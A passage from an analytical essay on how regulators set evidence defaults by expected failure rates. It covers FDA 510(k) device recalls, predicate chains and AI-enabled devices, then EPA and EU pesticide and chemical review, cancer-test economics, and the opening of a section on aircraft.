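Suppose that 1% of devices of an established type are failures, compared with 30% of wholly new designs, and that a new device has a 95% chance of resembling its predicate in every way that matters. Its chance of being a failure is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. About 60% of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the resemblance is misleading. In such a system, checking that the resemblance is real can matter more than checking the predicate's record.

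A device's class depends largely on how much harm a failure would do, so the three classes are weak evidence of how often anyone expects devices to fail. De Novo review is better evidence. Two class II devices may be capable of similar harm, but the manufacturer of the one without a predicate has to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. This is most likely because Congress and the FDA expect unfamiliar devices to fail more often than familiar ones, or are at least less sure that unfamiliar devices won't fail.

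### Recall rates by route

Researchers usually measure device failures by counting recalls. The FDA grades recalls by severity, but numbers them in the opposite order from device classes. A class I recall is the most serious and covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, which found that 80 (71%) of the 113 class I recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). Nearly all devices go through 510(k), so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer than average, though critics often cite such figures against the route.

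*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked every device cleared through 510(k) or given an original premarket approval from 2008 to 2017, and counted recalls through 2019 to get a true failure rate.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
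| Any recall within nine years (estimate) | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall within nine years (estimate) | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of recalls of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the rate of class I recalls. They had expected the opposite. Some earlier researchers had found 510(k) devices up to 11.5 times as likely to have a recall, probably in part because they counted supplements as separate devices. A supplement is a change to a device that already has premarket approval, and the FDA authorized 2,210 of them in 2025. It often does so on weak clinical data or none, so even the strictest route relies heavily on similarity to an earlier product.

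Premarket approval is for products that are risky to begin with, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of them, which find more faults, so their higher failure rate doesn't show that trials make devices more dangerous. The results suggest that the FDA is sorting devices sensibly, since the group given the stricter review fails more often even afterward. If a class I recall counts as a failure, then under the decision rule a group like the premarket-approval devices should be kept off the market without further evidence once a false approval is about 18 times as bad as a false rejection. For a group like the 510(k) devices, the multiple is about 130. Both multiples would be lower for devices that had not yet been reviewed.

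Nobody knows how many of the 3,012 recalled 510(k) devices a clinical trial would have stopped, but evidence from premarket approval, the stricter route, is discouraging. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk therapeutic devices approved by that route from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had been the subject of a serious recall and 10% of a class I recall. Most of the recalls had causes that predated approval, such as a design flaw, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. The pivotal studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

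Mooghali and colleagues found that study design was one of the few features of a device or its studies that predicted a recall. Class I recalls affected 33% of devices tested without a comparison group and 6% of those tested with one. Only 20 devices in the sample had a class I recall, so the size of that gap is very uncertain, but it is still a reason to keep pursuing better trials.

Recall rates also vary widely within the 510(k) route. In the Dubin data, companies recalled 16.1% of radiology devices but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices. These figures combine both routes, although all the physical medicine devices came through 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 6.2% among 3,194 devices. The same equivalence standard therefore covers groups of devices whose recall rates differ about sixfold.

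### What recalls miss

Some harmful products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, from the market without recalling it, so it would count as a success in a study of recalls. The FDA warned about power morcellators, surgical instruments that can spread cancerous tissue inside the body, but they were not formally recalled either.

A recall's grade can also mislead. Dubin and colleagues compare DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant with a surgical stapler. The stapler had a class I recall, which is more serious than the hip's class II recall, yet the hip did far more damage to public health. Recalls also depend on people reporting problems to a database that the FDA acknowledges may be incomplete and inaccurate. A widely used device attracts more reports than an equally faulty one that few hospitals buy.

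Dubin and colleagues think recalls understate the safety problem overall. But many recalls are for faults that a company can correct in an otherwise useful device, so the 10.7% figure is too high an estimate of how many devices do unacceptable harm. The 0.8% figure is probably too low. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many devices are harmless but don't work.

### Predicates with a history of recalls

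US rules let a company use a recalled device as its predicate, even if the recall was class I. Two studies in a January 2023 issue of *JAMA* examined the consequences.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. They identified predicates for 127, of which 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own. The 44% is not the risk for a new device with such a predicate, because the sample contains only recalled devices. To assess that risk, the researchers compared devices descended from recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

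Applying that multiple to the 0.8% rate in the Dubin data gives a risk of about 5%, almost the same as for devices with premarket approval. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different samples, but it suggests that a device whose predicate had a class I recall may belong in the group for which the FDA normally asks for a trial, rather than in the low-risk group.

*An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) reports the FDA's response that there were fewer than 150 recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. The agency was right that class I recalls are rare, but it compared five years of recalls with more than 40 years of clearances, at the Dubin study's average of 2,825 a year. The comparison implies a failure rate of about 0.1%, far below the 0.8% that Dubin and colleagues found by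 following devices over time. Even if the average rate is low, the rate could be much higher in a group that reviewers could easily identify.

The second study, Everhart and colleagues' *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), followed 35,176 devices from their clearance between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves, a risk of roughly one in five. Only 0.8% of devices had such predicates, and 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

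Everhart and colleagues also found somewhat higher recall rates among devices with more predicates, and somewhat lower rates among devices whose newest predicate was older. The second result fits the idea that a predicate's record is evidence about the new device, since faults in an older predicate have had more time to appear.

A recalled predicate may not cause the newer device's failure. Some products, such as infusion pumps, may be hard to make safely, so both the old and new versions have problems. The recall is a warning either way, so the distinction matters little when deciding how much evidence to require. On Everhart's figures, requiring more evidence whenever a predicate has an ongoing recall would affect about 6% of devices. A 2012 bill to reform the process failed in Congress.

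### Small differences along a chain

A predicate may have been cleared because it resembled an earlier device, which was cleared because it resembled one before that. Everhart and colleagues found that the newest predicate a company cited was 3.6 years old on average, and the oldest was 7.4 years old. At those intervals, a chain from 1976 to 2026 would contain between 7 and 14 clearances.

Suppose that each new device fails 10% more often than its predicate. After 7 steps the failure rate has nearly doubled, and after 14 it is 3.8 times the original. Each increase is too small to notice. If the predicate fails 1% of the time, a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. Many new devices are better than their predicates, but comparing each device only with the previous one gives no protection if each is slightly worse than the last.

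Critics call this gradual departure "predicate creep". The case study *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* says it happens partly because "intended use" and "indications for use" are not clearly defined, which has let the FDA clear heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. The chains of predicates can also be hard to reconstruct. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, argues that patients therefore cannot see why the FDA accepted a device as equivalent.

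Mersilene Mesh, a surgical mesh that was on sale before 1976, has 183 descendants, according to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*. Of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, two predated the 1976 law, so the FDA's website has no information on their safety or effectiveness. The FDA's database has no summaries for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mention laboratory tests without giving details and contain no clinical data.

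### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process did not thoroughly evaluate devices for safety and effectiveness. It recommended phasing the process out.

Equivalence shows at most that a new device is no worse than its predicate. If nobody has established that the predicate is safe and effective, equivalence doesn't establish that the new device is either. Years of sales are weak evidence that a product works, as the Drug Efficacy Study showed for older drugs.

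The FDA kept the 510(k) process but tightened it. According to Sarata, the agency said in November 2018 that it had raised its expectations for submissions, stopped companies from using more than 1,000 devices as predicates and moved to end 510(k) clearance for class III devices. Clearing class III devices this way began as a temporary measure for high-risk products already on sale in 1976, but the FDA cleared another 228 class III submissions between 2003 and 2007.

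Abolishing the 510(k) route would be drastic. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received 46 times as many 510(k) submissions as applications for premarket approval, and the recall data don't suggest that most of those devices need a trial. The case for stricter review is much stronger for devices with recalled predicates, long chains of predicates or designs that have changed substantially.

### AI-enabled devices

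It is hard to judge an AI-enabled device by its similarity to an earlier product. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through 510(k). Two programs that look for tumours in scans can have the same intended use and still miss different tumours, because their performance depends on their training data. Comparing descriptions of the programs won't reveal which tumours each one misses.

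*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

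Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference arises because many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for one year can only have had an early recall. After allowing for differences in follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk is still highest in the first year, although the total does not look worse than the 12.6% over nine years for 510(k) devices in general.

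A later analysis weakens the evidence linking clinical studies to fewer recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated a typical device's risk of recall in the first year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

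Hardware was a stronger predictor. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of AI devices therefore probably have little to do with AI. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, so their samples overlap and they are not independent tests. Missing clinical evidence probably does signal a higher failure rate, but nobody has measured well how much higher.

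Software can also change after clearance, and an update can make a product less like its predicate or the version the FDA reviewed. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025) identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls among AI devices.

### Generative AI and earlier access

In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Their outputs can vary and evolve, so equivalence is harder to establish than for traditional software. The agency proposes judging risk on two scales, neither of which requires a predicate.

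One scale measures how independently the product acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the levels from lowest to highest: information that does not direct the user, information that does, supervised action and full autonomy. A health risk score would sit near the bottom and a system that prescribes medication near the top. The other scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that risk generally rises along both scales. Products for patients may need stronger controls than products for doctors, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

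In the decision rule, the consequences scale measures how harmful a false approval would be, and the independence scale affects how many errors lead to harm. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and a doctor catches nine in ten of its errors, 0.2% of its outputs mislead the treatment, compared with 2% if the model acts alone. Neither scale measures how often the model is wrong, so the FDA would still need to find that out.

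The FDA's paper has no legal force. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. Comments were due by October 19.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It is already trying a version of this in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot programme for digital health devices. Under the pilot, the FDA can choose not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization for selected devices while their makers collect data from patients.

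That exchange depends on quick recalls and repairs. For the recalled AI devices in the Ren study, the median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting their data, 59% of the recalls they had found were still unresolved, including 20 after more than three years.

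## Pesticides and industrial chemicals: two defaults for similar substances

Pesticides include disinfectants and wood preservatives as well as weedkillers, insecticides and rat poison. Their makers design them to kill or repel living things, so a regulator has good reason to expect harm before seeing any test. In the United States, a company cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. EPA also oversees most industrial chemicals, but until 2016 a company could start making a new one unless the agency objected within 90 days.

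### What a pesticide maker has to show

US law sets two standards for pesticides, according to the Government Accountability Office report *Pesticides* (2013). To register a product, a company must supply data showing that normal use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that covers people as well as wildlife. Because the standard rules out only "unreasonable" effects, EPA can weigh the harm against benefits such as larger harvests. If residues could end up in food, EPA must also find a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm, counting exposure from everything people eat and from other sources outside work. It then sets a tolerance, which is the most residue that food may legally carry.

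Under the first standard, EPA can count a farmer's loss when it refuses a useful product. Under the food standard, that loss hardly matters, so the decision rule gives almost no weight to a false rejection, and even a small chance of harm justifies refusal.

The company runs the studies and EPA reviews them. The review takes 3 to 24 months, depending partly on whether EPA has reviewed a similar pesticide before. EPA usually doesn't ask for proof that a farm pesticide works, since farmers will stop buying one that doesn't. Pesticides that fail are therefore almost always harmful, while many drugs fail because they have no effect.

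### From a rat's dose to a child's

Toxicologists give a substance to groups of animals at several doses and look for the highest dose that causes no harmful effect. EPA normally divides that dose by ten, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again, because some people are more sensitive than others. In 1996 Congress added another tenfold factor to protect infants and children, though EPA may use a different margin if it has reliable data showing that margin is safe.

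Suppose the highest harmless dose in rats is 5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight.

| Step | Daily dose per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| Highest dose with no harmful effect in rats | 5 mg |
| Divide by 10 for differences between species | 0.5 mg |
| Divide by 10 for differences between people | 0.05 mg |
| Divide by 10 for children | 0.005 mg |

A child who weighs 15 kilograms may then take in up to 0.075 milligrams a day. That total has to cover exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home. According to EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts*, the agency must also consider the combined effect of pesticides that poison the body in the same way.

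Toxicologists know that the safety factors are round numbers. *Use of Short-Term Test Systems for the Prediction of the Hazard* (Glass, Jones and colleagues, 1990) calls the safety factor arbitrary and repeats an anonymous summary of the method: "Find a no effect level in animals, divide by 100, and pray." It also mentions later research that gave the factors more credibility.

Suppose that a tenfold factor is big enough to cover each of the three differences in sensitivity for 95% of substances, and that the differences are independent and, on a logarithmic scale, follow bell curves centred on no difference. With two factors, the permitted dose would be too high for about 3% of substances, and with three, for about 0.2%. The third factor would prevent most of the remaining errors, but it would also cut the permitted dose of every substance by nine-tenths, including the 97% for which the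 dose was already low enough.

The safety factors are one of several cautious assumptions in risk assessment. According to *Perils of Prudence*, a critique from the 1980s, most US agencies would choose assumptions that imply one cancer case per 10,000 people over assumptions that imply one per 100,000, even if the higher figure were much less likely to be accurate. The decision rule already gives extra weight to false approvals through the cost ratio, because they do so much harm. An agency that also inflates the probability to guard against that harm counts the same concern twice, and readers can't tell how much of its estimate comes from evidence and how much from caution.

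### Cautious screening, then fuller studies

EPA usually estimates exposure in tiers. It starts with assumptions that overstate exposure and collects better data only if the product fails under those assumptions. In the first tier for food, reviewers may assume that farmers treat the whole crop and that every item carries the maximum legal residue.

The same child eats 200 grams of apples a day, and the proposed limit is 0.5 milligrams of residue per kilogram of apples. Under the cautious assumptions, the child takes in 0.1 milligrams a day, a third more than the permitted dose. Reviewers then look for real data. If these show that farmers treat only a quarter of the apples, and that the treated ones carry an average of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, the child's average intake is 0.005 milligrams a day, or 7% of the permitted dose. The same pesticide therefore fails the first tier and easily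 passes the second.

Tests on wildlife also get more realistic in stages. For honeybees, researchers first dose individual bees in a laboratory. If the results are worrying, they study colonies under controlled conditions, and then colonies in open fields.

A first tier like this has high sensitivity and low specificity. Suppose it flags 99% of unsafe uses and half of the safe ones. If 10% of 1,000 proposed uses are unsafe, 451 pass, only one of which is unsafe, and the other 549 go on to the expensive studies. If 90% are unsafe, only 59 pass, nine of which are unsafe, and 941 go on. The screen would then save very little work, and a worrying 15% of the uses it passed would be unsafe. Tiered testing therefore makes most sense when a regulator expects many products to be safe. EPA may presume that an untested pesticide is harmful, but its testing scheme suits a failure rate well below 90%.

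Screening in stages can permanently eliminate a dangerous chemical if the first stage is crude. The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) raised this problem when it examined ways of choosing which of more than 50,000 substances to test. It also noted that screeners usually assess exposure in less detail than toxicity, so they may miss chemicals that reach people by an unusual route. The council suggested re-examining some of the chemicals eliminated in early stages. It found that the designers of existing schemes had chosen their stages rather subjectively, and it doubted that those schemes were as efficient as they could be.

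### The EU's bar on hazardous substances

European regulators also estimate doses and exposures, but they exclude some substances based on hazard alone. A hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, while a risk also depends on how much of it reaches people. A 2009 EU regulation generally bars approval of an active substance (the ingredient that kills pests) if officials classify it as a known or presumed cause of cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm in people. The regulation also excludes substances that disrupt hormones, and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It allows narrow exceptions, such as when exposure is negligible.

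If the apple pesticide were in one of these groups, the EU would normally reject it even though a child's intake is only 7% of the permitted dose. This rule makes sense if regulators distrust exposure estimates, perhaps because farmers don't always follow the label, or if they consider cancer or birth defects so much worse than losing a pesticide that even a small risk is too much. The EU accepts that it will reject some substances that would have done no harm at the doses people actually receive.

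### What happened to the old pesticides

The US and the EU later reviewed pesticides that had gone on sale under weaker rules, much as the FDA did with old drugs. In 1988 Congress told EPA to re-examine every pesticide first registered before November 1984, and in 1993 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began reviewing existing substances. The US figures below come from EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review*, and the European ones are Commission figures that EUbusiness published.

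| | US reregistration | EU review |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | 613 cases, covering about 1,150 active ingredients | About 1,000 active substances |
| Kept, in some cases with new limits | 384 (63%) | About 250 (26%) |
| Failed on the evidence | No separate figure | About 70 (7%) |
| Dropped out without a full decision | 229 (37%) | About 670 (67%) |

Most of the European substances that disappeared did so because companies never submitted a dossier of safety studies, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. In the US, a case dropped out if every registration in it ended before EPA reached a decision.

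A missing dossier doesn't prove that a substance is harmful. Studies are expensive, and a company won't pay for them if the product has a small market, its patent has expired and rivals would share the benefit, or a newer product has replaced it. By late 2016 EPA had finished with 20,354 individual products and cancelled 11,702 of them, or 57%. The reasons can be ordinary, since EPA cancels products when companies fail to pay the annual maintenance fee or ask to give up the registration. Those fees mainly fund the re-evaluation of older chemicals (EPA, 2026), so some products left the market because nobody would pay towards their review.

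The missing dossiers leave the failure rate very uncertain. Failures made up 7% of Europe's old substances if every one that dropped out was safe, and 74% if every one was harmful. About 320 substances got a full decision, and 70 of them (22%) failed. Companies presumably gave up most readily on substances they expected to fail, which would make the rate higher among the dropouts. If it was twice as high, about 36% of all the old substances were failures. But companies might also have dropped harmless substances with tiny sales, so the difference could be small.

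At a failure rate of 7%, the decision rule favours keeping unreviewed substances off the market if a false approval is at least about 13 times as bad as a false rejection. At 22%, a ratio of 3.6 is enough. Most people would probably put the ratio for a pesticide on food above 3.6, and many would put it above 13, so refusing by default looks reasonable across most of the plausible range.

EPA also restricted pesticides that stayed on the market after the reviews, ending some uses and requiring buffer zones or protective clothing for others. A pesticide could therefore fail for one crop and pass for another, and a count of the pesticides still on the market does not include those failures.

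EPA is now reviewing older pesticides a second time, including many that survived the first review. By the time of an EPA schedule update, it had reached final or interim decisions in more than 550 of the 726 cases registered before October 2007, and had cancelled some or all uses in 120. For conventional pesticides, which are mostly synthetic, EPA reported that 25% had lost at least one use, and it imposed new limits to protect health or wildlife in nearly 70% of decided cases. Congress had set an October 2022 deadline for the reviews, then extended it by four years. By 2024, 789 cases were due by the new date, according to Messina (2024), who ran EPA's pesticide office.

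The substances that survived European review have a similar record. The campaign group PAN Europe counts 54 active substances that have lost approval since 2011 because periodic renewal revealed risks to health or the environment. Regulators had put only 23 of them (43%) on the list of substances that companies should try to replace. PAN Europe cites these figures to argue against a Commission proposal to make approvals unlimited by default. The group has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that regulators who review only the substances they already suspect will miss failures that a regular review of everything would find.

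According to the European Commission, the EU once had more than 1,000 active substances and now has about 500, roughly a quarter of which are low-risk products such as microorganisms and plant extracts. The 54 losses equal about a tenth of the current 500, but the true rate per renewal is probably higher because many of the 500 have not yet come up for renewal.

### Registration before all the data arrive

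EPA can grant a conditional registration, which lets a company sell a pesticide while still gathering missing data. GAO describes three situations in which the law allows this: the product is identical or very similar to one already on the market, the company wants to add a new use to an existing product, or the product has a new active ingredient and EPA introduced a data requirement too recently for the company to have met it.

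For similar products and new uses, EPA must find that approval won't significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. This is close to the reasoning behind 510(k) clearance for medical devices. For a new ingredient, EPA must find that the pesticide won't cause unreasonable harm while the company completes the studies, and that its use is in the public interest. Companies typically get one to four years to finish these studies.

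The arrangement can work only if somebody checks that the studies arrive, and GAO found that EPA had no reliable way to do this. EPA's database did not let officials change a product's status once the company had met the conditions, and staff had classified some registrations as "conditional" for reasons with no basis in the law, such as a change to a label. EPA could not reliably count conditional registrations or say how many companies had missed their deadlines. GAO warned that a pesticide could stay on sale for years without EPA receiving or reviewing the data. GAO had first criticised the record-keeping in 1986, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013).

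Critics often cite a larger number. Pesticide Action Network, another campaign group, says that about 11,000 of the more than 16,000 pesticides on the market in 2010 had conditional registrations. The database faults that GAO described almost certainly make that figure too high.

EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) recounts that GAO recommended that staff track the missing studies by a uniform method until EPA could build an automated system. EPA accepted the recommendations but denied that bad records had made any product unsafe. In 2014 it checked the active ingredients it had first conditionally registered since fiscal year 2000. According to AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014), the vast majority of companies had submitted their data, and EPA had reviewed the data and found that they generally supported the original decisions. This is reassuring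 about new ingredients, where an error would matter most, but it is little evidence about similar products and new uses, which EPA's check did not cover.

GAO also surveyed 35 interested organisations and experts, 24 of whom replied. Some said conditional registration brought new technology to market sooner, and others objected to the sale of products before EPA had fully evaluated them. Both groups could be right, because conditional registration reduces delay but somewhat raises the chance of false approval. The trade-off is worse if nobody follows up on the missing studies.

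### Industrial chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most chemicals that are not pesticides, drugs, cosmetics or food. About 62,000 substances already in commerce stayed on the market without review. A company that wanted to make a new one had to notify EPA 90 days in advance and hand over any safety data it already had. It didn't have to generate new data, and most notices contained no toxicity tests, so EPA's scientists had to estimate the hazard largely by comparing the chemical's structure with those of better-known substances.

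Manufacture could begin if EPA did nothing within the review period, which it could extend. The agency could demand tests, but generally only after showing that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that exposure would be substantial. Without test data, the possible risk was hard to show.

Before 2016, EPA restricted or otherwise acted on roughly a tenth to a fifth of new chemicals, depending on the period and what counts as action. The rest could enter the market without a formal finding that they were safe. In four decades, the agency used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, and in 1991 a court struck down most of its asbestos ban.

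In June 2016 Congress changed the default for new chemicals by requiring EPA to reach a finding on each one before manufacture can start. If EPA lacks the information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that limits the chemical or requires tests. Since then most new chemicals have probably left review with some restriction, though the share has varied with how strictly each administration has read the law.

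### When a cancer test is worth running

In the 1980s, when tens of thousands of chemicals were in use untested, the economist Lester Lave and the physician Gilbert Omenn treated the choice of which ones to test as a problem in decision theory. The standard cancer test exposes rats and mice to high doses of a chemical for two years. By the end of the decade, it cost on the order of $1 million per chemical. Short-term tests, which look for genetic damage in bacteria or cells, cost a tiny fraction of that.

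In *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, Omenn and Lave (1986) wrote that most of the chemicals people encounter had never been properly tested for carcinogenicity, and that the newest short-term tests were accurate enough to screen them. Their 1988 model in *Screening Toxic Chemicals* compares a test's price with the cost of the mistakes it prevents, including clearing chemicals that cause cancer and flagging ones that don't. In the model, the best screening test isn't necessarily the most accurate or the cheapest.

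Later that year Lave and other colleagues applied the approach to the rodent test. Half of the chemicals the US National Toxicology Program had tested produced tumours in rats or mice, but results for the two species matched only 70% of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubts Raised on Testing for Carcinogens*. Rats and mice resemble each other more than either resembles people, so Lave's team reckoned that rodent tests would correctly predict the human result at most 70% of the time. Their cost-benefit analysis favoured classifying most chemicals on short-term tests, the Los Angeles Times' *Rat Studies’ Value Doubted* reported.

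To illustrate the reasoning with made-up costs, suppose that wrongly restricting a harmless chemical costs society $1 million and wrongly clearing a carcinogen costs $10 million. The rodent test correctly classifies 70% of carcinogens and 70% of harmless chemicals.

| Share of chemicals that cause cancer | After a positive result | After a negative result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
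| 1% | Allow | Allow | $0 |
| 10% | Restrict | Allow | $330,000 |
| 50% | Restrict | Restrict | $0 |

If 10% of the chemicals cause cancer, restricting all of them without testing costs an average of $900,000 per chemical, and allowing all of them costs $1 million. Following the test result costs $570,000, which is $330,000 less than restricting them all. If 1% or 50% cause cancer, the test result never changes the decision. A test this inaccurate is useful only if between about 4% and 19% of the chemicals cause cancer.

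Even at 10%, the rodent test isn't worth running, because it costs $1 million and saves $330,000. A cheap short-term test that is right only 65% of the time saves $235,000, nearly all of it profit. If the ten-to-one ratio between the costs of the two errors stays the same, the rodent test becomes the better choice only when a wrongful restriction costs more than about $10 million.

The 70% figure is open to doubt, because two tests that often disagree can both be fairly accurate. If rats and mice each gave the right answer for people 82% of the time and erred independently, they would agree with each other 70% of the time. The limit Lave's team proposed depends on their biological argument, which is plausible but can't be checked directly because nobody can run the equivalent experiment on people. Rodent tests also seem better at catching carcinogens than at clearing harmless chemicals, since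 nearly all known human carcinogens also cause cancer in animals.

The share of chemicals that cause cancer is even harder to estimate. Many people assumed it was about 10%, partly because of a 1969 study in which 11 of 120 chemicals caused cancer. But according to a table published by the Hoover Institution, when researchers retested 34 of the chemicals that had tested negative in that study, 17 were positive. The same table includes positive results for 79 of 194 commercial pesticides, or 41%.

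The positive rate can differ from the base rate, though, which is the share of chemicals that cause cancer. If a test is right 70% of the time and 10% of the chemicals cause cancer, 34% will test positive. With the same test, a positive rate of 41% would imply that about 28% of the pesticides cause cancer. The positive rate also depends on how many groups of animals researchers use. *Nomination of the National Toxicology Program Rodent Bioassay for ICCVAM Review*, a request for the government to check the test's validity, found that 39% of chemicals were positive in an average single group, such as male rats, but 68% were positive in at least one of the four groups of male and female rats and mice. It adds that officials picked many of the early chemicals because they already suspected them of causing cancer.

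Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay’s Flaws*, report that of 259 substances that caused cancer in at least one group of animals, the National Toxicology Program later classified 89 as known or probable human carcinogens, and EPA classified only 40 that way. The gap between the animal results and these classifications is too large to justify treating half of all chemicals as failures. However, Manuppello and Willett worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal testing, and a substance that never made an official list may still be dangerous.

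Dose explains some of the gap. *Can Estragole in Fennel Seed Decoctions Really Be Considered a Danger*, a safety review of fennel tea, notes that researchers generally use about 50 animals of each sex and species at each dose. If a chemical gives tumours to 1% of animals, a group of 50 has a 61% chance of showing none. High doses make the effect easier to see, but they also reveal hazards that may not matter at the doses people receive. A yes-or-no test also treats weak and powerful carcinogens alike, so Gold, Slone and Ames measure potency as well, using the daily dose that would halve an animal's chance of staying free of tumours over a lifetime.

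EPA scientists are still working on the problem that Lave and Omenn posed. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) includes the cost of delay as well as the price of a toxicity test and the uncertainty that remains after it. Counting delay further favours quick tests.

### Different failure rates or different politics?

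Some substances fall under both US systems. Ethylene oxide is a pesticide when a company uses it to sterilise spices or medical equipment, and an industrial chemical when a factory turns it into antifreeze. It is equally toxic in both uses, so the choice of default must depend on something other than toxicity.

The cancer data give little reason to think that pesticides fail more often than other chemicals. In the government's programme, 41% of commercial pesticides tested positive, compared with about half of all chemicals, although the comparison is loose because suspicious chemicals were selected for testing. Pesticides may well be worse in other respects. For example, many insecticides attack the nervous system, which works in much the same way in insects and people.

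Differences in exposure better explain why pesticides face a stricter default than industrial chemicals. Farmers spread pesticides over fields and food, whereas some industrial chemicals never leave a sealed vessel. A pesticide will therefore do more harm, on average, than an equally toxic industrial chemical, so a stricter default would make sense even if the failure rates were equal. But this can't justify the more lenient default for industrial chemicals that end up in furniture, clothing or drinking water.

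Cost matters too, because companies introduce far more new industrial chemicals than new pesticide ingredients, and many of the industrial chemicals sell in small quantities. A full set of pesticide studies would cost more than some of these chemicals would ever earn. As in Lave and Omenn's analysis, an expensive test may not be worth running when little is at stake. That argument supports cheap screening tests, but before 2016 the law did not require even those.

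The treatment of older chemicals is the hardest part to explain without politics. Congress let 62,000 existing substances stay on the market unreviewed while asking EPA to review every new one. Years of use provide some evidence that a chemical is safe, but they reveal little about cancers that take decades to appear. Existing chemicals also had more defenders than chemicals nobody had made yet, because manufacturers, workers and customers would have been hurt by their loss.

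The 2016 reform also shows that the share of new chemicals EPA restricts is a poor measure of the failure rate. That share rose several-fold after June 2016 because Congress had told EPA to treat missing data as a reason to restrict a chemical. Before then, EPA had usually let chemicals through when data were missing.

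## Aircraft: failures must be too rare to observe in testing

Aviation regulators publish a maximum failure rate, whereas the assumed failure rates for drugs, devices and pesticides have to be inferred. In the United States and Europe, a system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to approved aircraft, so it does not indicate how many proposed designs regulators expect to be unsafe. It is also so low that no manufacturer could fly a new aircraft long enough to show that it meets the limit.

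### Type certification

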